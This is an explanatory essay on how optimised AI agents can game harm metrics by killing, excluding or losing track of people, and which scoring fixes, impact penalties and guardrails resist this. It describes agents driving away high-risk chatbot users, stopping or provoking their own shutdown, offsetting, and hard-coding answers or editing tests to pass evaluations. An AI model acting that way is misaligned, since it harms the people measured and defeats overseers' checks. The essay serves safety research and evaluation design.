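Farquhar and colleagues proposed path-specific objectives for AI agents in 2022. The designer chooses something the agent should not use to improve its score, then calculates the score as if the agent had left it alone. Richens and colleagues note that this approach also compares what an agent does with a baseline.

For a harm measure, the designer could choose membership of the population at risk. Let $M(\bar a)$ be the group that would remain if the agent followed a default plan, and let $a$ be the plan it actually follows. The agent then minimizes

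$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y(a,\,M(\bar a))\right],$$

where $Y$ is the number of people harmed. This means that a better treatment still improves the score, but changing who is present does not.

In the example of 1,000 people, removing the 100 high-risk people after treating everyone lowers the plain count from 14.5 to 4.5. A path-specific objective gives 14.5 either way, because it still includes the harms the 100 would have suffered if they had stayed and received the treatment. The evaluator can't observe those harms once the people have gone, so it has to predict them. If it bases the prediction on the people who remain, the estimate will be too low, and removal will again improve the score.

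The designer also has to block every route, including cancelled scans and deaths. Even then, blocking a route only stops the agent from using it to improve the score, and the agent may have other reasons to do the same thing. Suppose the agent also has to keep costs down, and the 100 high-risk patients need the most staff time. Discharging them would leave the harm score at 14.5 and save money, so the agent would still discharge them.

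## Which fixes work for AI rewards and evaluations

Drugs and operations have the same effects no matter how researchers score them, so a fix that gives accurate results in a trial may still fail when an optimizer works against it.

### How a trial differs from an optimizer

In a clinical trial, researchers choose the treatment, the outcome and the analysis before they enrol anyone. If the drug kills patients who were about to suffer the measured harm, the result may mislead people, but nobody chose the drug for that reason. A training algorithm, by contrast, may compare thousands of policies by their scores, and it will tend to select a policy that scores better because it removes people.

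A randomised trial also has a comparison group with the same mix of patients, which an AI agent running a whole service usually lacks. Its developers can compare this year's harm rate with last year's, but they can't tell from that whether the agent prevented harm or removed the people at risk.

In a well-run trial, the people who follow up with patients do not gain from a good result, and they often do not know who received which treatment. By contrast, an AI agent that controls an appointment system or a folder of test files helps produce the records that determine its score.

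Many large trials also have a safety monitoring committee of independent experts who review the results while the trial is running and can recommend stopping it. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. In 1989 the trial stopped using two of the drugs early because more patients were dying on them than on a placebo. Both drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, so an optimizer scored only on that would have kept prescribing them.

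A similar committee could oversee an AI agent. It would see deaths, departures and missing records as well as the score, and could switch the agent off. But a trial committee may meet only every few months, and an agent could cancel a thousand scans in a minute, so the committee would need automatic limits that halt the agent between meetings. If developers then train the agent on how often it gets halted, it may learn to stay just inside those limits.

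### The fixes under optimisation

The table shows whether each fix still works when an optimizer is trying to lower the score by removing people.

| Fix | Killing | Exclusion | Censoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roster | No. The dead stay in the denominator but can no longer suffer the harm. | Yes, if someone else draws up the roster. | No. The roster shows who is missing, but not whether they came to harm. |
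| Missing people count as harmed | No. A person with a recorded death is not missing. | No. It adds a reason to refuse people who are hard to follow. | Yes, if someone else controls the length and quality of follow-up. |
| Composite of harm and death | Mostly, if a death counts for more than a harm. A plan can still cause deaths if it prevents enough harms. | No. Refusing frail people gains more than before. | No. Unrecorded deaths do not count. |
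| Ranking, such as the win ratio | Partly. Small benefits to many people can outweigh deaths. | No. It ranks only people who enrolled. | No. Hiding a death can turn a loss into a tie. |
| Survival constraint | Partly. It limits total deaths, so the optimizer may kill some people if it saves others. | No. The limit is easier to meet without frail people. | No. Deaths after contact ends do not count towards the limit. |
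| Reporting both risks | No. The second figure warns readers but does not affect the score. | No. Neither figure covers people who never enrolled. | No. Ending observation can lower both figures. |
| Fixed-stratum estimand | No. It ignores deaths outside the stratum, and killing can change who belongs to it. | No. Refusing high-risk people changes who is in the stratum. | No. Someone still has to observe the outcomes. |

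No single fix works against all three kinds of removal, but a designer can combine the first three:

$$\text{score}=\frac{H+wD+mM}{N}.$$

$N$ is the number of people on a roster that an outsider draws up, $H$ is the number harmed, $D$ the number who die of something else and $M$ the number missing. The weight on deaths, $w$, must be greater than 1, as before, and the weight on missing people, $m$, must be at least as large as $w$. If $w$ is 10 and $m$ is 1, an optimizer that kills someone and hides the death adds 1 to the numerator instead of 10.

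That penalizes ordinary dropout heavily. If 50 of the 1,000 people in the earlier example move away and $m$ is 10, they add 500 to a numerator that would otherwise be about 29. The optimizer can then improve its score much more by keeping track of people than by protecting them.

### Repairing a crisis chatbot's objective

Suppose a charity runs a crisis-support chatbot and trains it to lower the number of self-harm events per 1,000 active users. A user counts as active if they sent a message in the past month, and the charity learns of an event only when a user mentions it to the chatbot. Of 10,000 active users, 1,000 have a 5% chance of harming themselves in the coming month, and the other 9,000 have a 0.2% chance. The expected number of events is 50 in the first group and 18 in the second, for an overall rate of 6.8 per 1,000 active users.

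If the chatbot prevented a quarter of these events, the rate would fall to 5.1. If it gave the high-risk users such cold or useless replies that they all stopped writing at the start of the month, the rate would fall to 2.0 (18 events among 9,000 users). Training could favour those replies even if the system had no representation of driving people away.

The charity could first keep everyone who was active on the first of the month in the denominator. This change alone makes the problem worse. Driving away the high-risk users now gives a rate of 1.8, because they still count as users but nobody records what happens to them.

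The next fix is for the charity to link its roster to hospital records, with users' consent, to find out what happens to people who leave. If every event led to a hospital visit, the chatbot would gain nothing by driving people away. But many people never go to hospital, and the chatbot could lower the figure by making users less willing to seek treatment. A user who died before reaching hospital would count as unharmed.

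The charity therefore adds deaths from the national register and pays independent researchers to interview a random sample of 1,000 users. The sample would probably include only about seven events, too few to tell whether the chatbot had prevented a quarter of them. If 300 people do not reply and the charity counts them all as harmed, those 300 far outnumber the five or so events that the other 700 report. The chatbot could then improve its score most by persuading people to answer surveys.

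Even with perfect follow-up, the chatbot could keep high-risk people off the roster by asking newcomers whether they are in immediate danger and sending those who say yes to a telephone helpline before they register. The charity can't simply forbid this, because it may be the right advice. It could instead add people to the roster when a doctor or school refers them, and count them even if they never write to the chatbot. But if the chatbot treats the most vulnerable patients badly, doctors may stop referring them.

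Random assignment helps when a chatbot's score could change because different people are being referred. A charity can randomly assign each referred person to the chatbot or a helpline and score the chatbot on the difference in outcomes between the two groups. A change in who gets referred then affects both groups alike. But the chatbot could still send so many of its own users to the helpline that people in the other group can't get through. Those people would do worse, which would raise the chatbot's score.

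If the charity gave the helpline separate staff for each group, the chatbot could still call an ambulance for every user who sounded unhappy. Some users would spend weeks on locked wards, where they would have fewer chances to harm themselves. The charity could add a measure of freedom or well-being to the score, but it would have to decide how much freedom is worth giving up to prevent one incident of self-harm.

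No change to the score can count people who never ask for help because a friend told them what happened when the friend asked. They aren't on any referral list, and nothing connects them to the chatbot. The score would also miss self-harm that happens after the last follow-up. The charity could track the self-harm rate across the whole region, but a few dozen extra events would be hard to notice among thousands.

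The charity could avoid much of this by training the chatbot on clinicians' ratings of its conversations instead of on self-harm events, and using the self-harm figure only as a check. The ratings would have their own flaws, and choosing between versions of the chatbot by their self-harm figures would still weakly optimise for those figures.

### Penalties for ending an episode

The penalty for each hour that the hospital-ward agent leaves unobserved gives it a reason to influence whether staff switch it off. If the penalty still applies when staff end the session early, the agent gains by stopping them. If it doesn't, the agent gains by alarming staff into switching it off, because it expects to lose four points for falls if it stays on for the full eight hours.

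A better arrangement is for someone else to keep recording falls for the full eight hours and count them against the agent, no matter who ended the session. The agent then gains nothing by crashing. But if it is good at preventing falls, more patients will fall without it, so it still has a reason to avoid being switched off.

### Penalties for changing the world

A designer who can't list every kind of removal might charge the agent for changing the world at all. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, study rewards of the form

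$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The penalty depends on the distance $d$ between the next state, $s_{t+1}$, and a baseline state, $s'_{t+1}$, and $\beta$ scales the penalty.

If the baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, the agent is penalized for changes that people make. In one test environment, a conveyor-belt restaurant, such an agent takes a dish off the belt to stop a customer from eating it.

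A more natural baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Killing someone who would otherwise have lived then counts as a large change, so the agent is penalized for it. But the agent is also penalized for as long as someone it saved stays alive. Suppose a hospital agent earns 10 points for reviving a patient whose heart has stopped, and loses 1 point for every hour in which the world differs from the baseline, where the patient is dead. If the patient lives for the remaining eight hours of the session, the agent ends with 2 points. If the agent collects its reward and then lets the patient die, it keeps nearly all 10.

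Researchers call it offsetting when an agent achieves its goal and then undoes the result. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated it with an agent that earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. The agent took the vase off and then put it back. A commenter under *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* describes the same problem for an agent that deflects an asteroid. Everything people do afterwards counts as a change, because without the agent there would be no people.

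Krakovna and colleagues' fix is a stepwise baseline, which compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent receives one penalty for reviving the patient. After that, the patient is alive in the baseline, so the agent would receive another penalty for killing the patient.

This repair can leave an agent with no reason to prevent a harm it has set in motion. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that accelerates along a road where a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. Once the car is moving, it will hit the pedestrian if the agent does nothing, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to brake.

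Vika suggests going back to the baseline in which the agent never acts, and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. The hospital agent might earn 1.25 points for each hour the patient is alive, which adds up to the same 10 points over eight hours. The hourly reward is larger than the hourly penalty of 1 point, so the agent no longer gains by letting the patient die.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give three objections to using rewards to prevent offsetting. A reward large enough to prevent it may also make the agent ignore the damage it does along the way. Some tasks have no finished state to reward. An agent that keeps receiving rewards has a reason to stop people from switching it off. They conclude that offsetting is "still an unsolved problem".

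The distance measure matters too. One option is to ask only whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. Once one person has died it can't, so further deaths cost nothing extra. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which averages over every possible state $s$:

$$d=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s}\max\{R(s';s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\}.$$

In the simplest version, $R(x;y)$ is the highest chance of ever getting from state $x$ to state $y$. This measure penalizes each extra death, but not equally. If the states record only which of ten people are alive, the first death puts half of all states out of reach, the second a further quarter, and the tenth about a thousandth.

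These penalties work least well against removal by neglect. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) explains that the baseline is meant to exclude bad outcomes that the agent did not cause. If patients get scans only when the agent books them, the agent can keep their tumours off the record by doing nothing, without penalty. Lindner and colleagues point out that inaction is not always safe, since an agent that does nothing while driving on a motorway will probably crash.

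### Guardrails that block risky actions

Another approach is to have a separate system check an agent's actions before they take effect. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The guardrail does not reward the agent for lowering the probability further, so it adds no incentive to remove people.

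However, the agent may already have that incentive, and the guardrail blocks removal only if its definition of harm includes removal. Suppose a patient has a 5% chance of developing cancer, and the guardrail defines harm as developing cancer and allows at most a 1% chance of it. The guardrail would block a plan to leave the patient alone but approve giving the patient a lethal poison, because the poison cuts the chance of cancer to zero.

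*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail that blocks any action too likely to violate a plausible reading of a safety rule, so it does not depend on one definition. It can also refer difficult cases to people. Poisoning a patient violates almost every reading of "do not harm patients", so a guardrail with accurate predictions should stop the agent from killing people.

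A limit on the risk of each action is less effective against actions with small risks. If cancelling one smoker's scan has a 0.1% chance of causing a death, a 1% limit allows it. If the agent cancels 1,000 such scans and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one death is 63%. Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper gives a similar calculation, in which a 10% risk on each of 25 actions produces a total risk of about 93%.

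Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, measure the harm that an answer adds compared with giving no answer:

$$\operatorname{logit}P(H\mid\text{answer})-\operatorname{logit}P(H\mid\text{no answer}),\qquad \operatorname{logit}p=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The guardrail withholds the answer if this difference reaches a limit, $\alpha$. If the chance of harm without an answer is 1% and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the guardrail allows answers that raise it to just under 1.1%. But 25 such answers could raise it to about 11% if their effects on this scale add up. The paper acknowledges this problem and suggests giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers.

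It also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and says that the limit needs separate analysis where this is false. The crisis chatbot is such a case, because not answering someone who has just asked for help may be the most dangerous option.

These guardrails may handle missing records better than an ordinary score does. The 2024 paper considers two theories, one that predicts when harm happens and one that predicts when somebody records it. While the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, so more data can't show which is right. A cautious guardrail keeps every theory that fits well enough and uses the highest estimate of harm among them. If the first theory also treats tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail should block the first attempt. If an attempt succeeds, the records will start to fit the second theory better, and the guardrail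 may eventually discard the first theory.

Keeping many theories makes the guardrail very cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested this in a game where an agent chose among ten options for up to 25 turns, and a payoff above a set level caused a fatal explosion. A guardrail that kept a wide range of theories blocked almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. Keeping only the most likely theories usually led the guardrail to underestimate the risk of the dangerous options.

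The guardrail's predictions must also not depend on what would raise the agent's score. The 2026 paper proposes training the predictor only to explain a fixed set of data, never on what happens after people use its predictions. The predictor is then somewhat like a trial's follow-up staff, who gain nothing from a good result. The paper argues that this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident, because such a predictor would have to make many coordinated mistakes.

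Its example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let serious harm through, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If each mistake had a 1% chance and the mistakes were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence. The figure would be far too low if one misconception caused all the mistakes. For example, a guardrail that did not count driving users away as harm would approve every message that drove them away. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data, and it takes the definition of harm as given. They write that finding a definition that withstands optimisation "would, on its own, arguably already solve the alignment problem".

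### An outcome for every test item

The evaluator of an AI model can fix the list of test items before the model sees it and require exactly one outcome for every item. This is harder for a hospital, because patients can move away or die.

Reports of randomised trials usually include a participant-flow diagram, as the CONSORT reporting guidelines recommend. It shows how many people the researchers assessed, excluded, assigned to each group, lost and analysed, and why people left. The table does the same for two versions of an imaginary model on a safety test.

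| Stage | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Items assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Withdrawn by the evaluator as faulty | 10 | 10 |
| Run crashed or timed out | 10 | 70 |
| Model declined to answer | 80 | 220 |
| Model answered | 900 | 700 |
| Unsafe answers | 72 | 35 |

Unsafe answers fall from 8% to 5% of the answers given, so the new model looks safer. If crashed runs count as unsafe and the denominator is all 990 valid items, the rate rises from 8.3% to 10.6%. The table doesn't show which comparison is closer to the truth, so the evaluator should investigate the 60 extra crashes, perhaps by rerunning those items on a system that the model can't crash.

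Evaluators can also exclude items. The Qwen team's paper *The Verification Horizon* found that tasks a model never solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions or tests that did not match them. Removing faulty tasks is reasonable, but an evaluator who decides which ones are faulty after seeing the model fail may also remove tasks that are merely hard. It is safer to judge the instructions and tests without looking at the model's results, and to report how many items there were before any were removed.

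A complete list of outcomes still doesn't show how the model achieved them. The Qwen team added a quality check for each task and monitored the agent's actions as it worked. On three sets of software tasks, the share the agent solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The team still concludes that no fixed reward will keep working as models improve, and that developers have to continue updating their checks.

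### A permitted way to report failure

Agents sometimes cheat because a task, as set, can't be completed honestly. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested whether agents cheat less when they have a way to report the fault. The study used nine programming problems with faulty tests, some of which rejected correct solutions. Under each condition, eight models tried each problem five times, for a total of 360 attempts.

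In some conditions, the agent had an escalation channel, a tool for reporting a problem to an independent authority. In some, it had a written policy against hard-coding answers and editing the tests. Gomez counted an attempt as hacking if the agent hard-coded answers or edited the tests, even if its solution was also correct.

| Condition | Attempts with hacking | Attempts in which the agent used the tool |
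|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | – |
| One-sentence instruction not to cheat | 16.9% | – |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| Written policy | 9.7% | – |
| Tool and policy | 5.3% | 26.4% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped hacking entirely. All the remaining cases came from two Gemini models, one of which hacked more than at baseline when it had only the tool or only the policy. The agents did not seem to use reports as an excuse to give up, since they solved about as many problems with both measures (52.5%) as with neither (50.6%). They correctly identified the fault in 153 of their 154 reports.

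The agents had often noticed the faults anyway. Across all conditions, they raised a concern about the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 44% of attempts, but mentioned one in their submitted answer in only 12%. This suggests they needed a clear way to report faults more than they needed help finding them.

The size of the effect is uncertain, because there were only nine problems and their baseline hacking rates ranged from 2.5% to 77.5%. Gomez also left out six models that rarely hacked at baseline. The instructions included the advice that escalation "is always preferable to gaming the tests", so part of the effect may have come from that advice instead of the tool.

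None of the models had trained on a score that counted these reports, so the study doesn't show how such training would affect them. If a report removed a task from the denominator, a model could raise its success rate by reporting every hard task as faulty, which would be another form of exclusion.

One remedy is to check each report and give a point only if the fault is real. Suppose a model thinks a task has a 10% chance of being faulty and that it has a 30% chance of solving the task if it is sound. Reporting a fault earns 0.1 points on average and an honest attempt earns 0.27, so the model does better by trying. If its chance of solving a sound task is only 5%, an attempt earns 0.045 points on average, and the model does better by reporting a fault. Deducting a tenth of a point for each false report lowers the average for reporting to 0.01, which makes trying better again. A larger deduction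 would discourage more false reports, but it would also discourage reports of real faults when the model wasn't sure.
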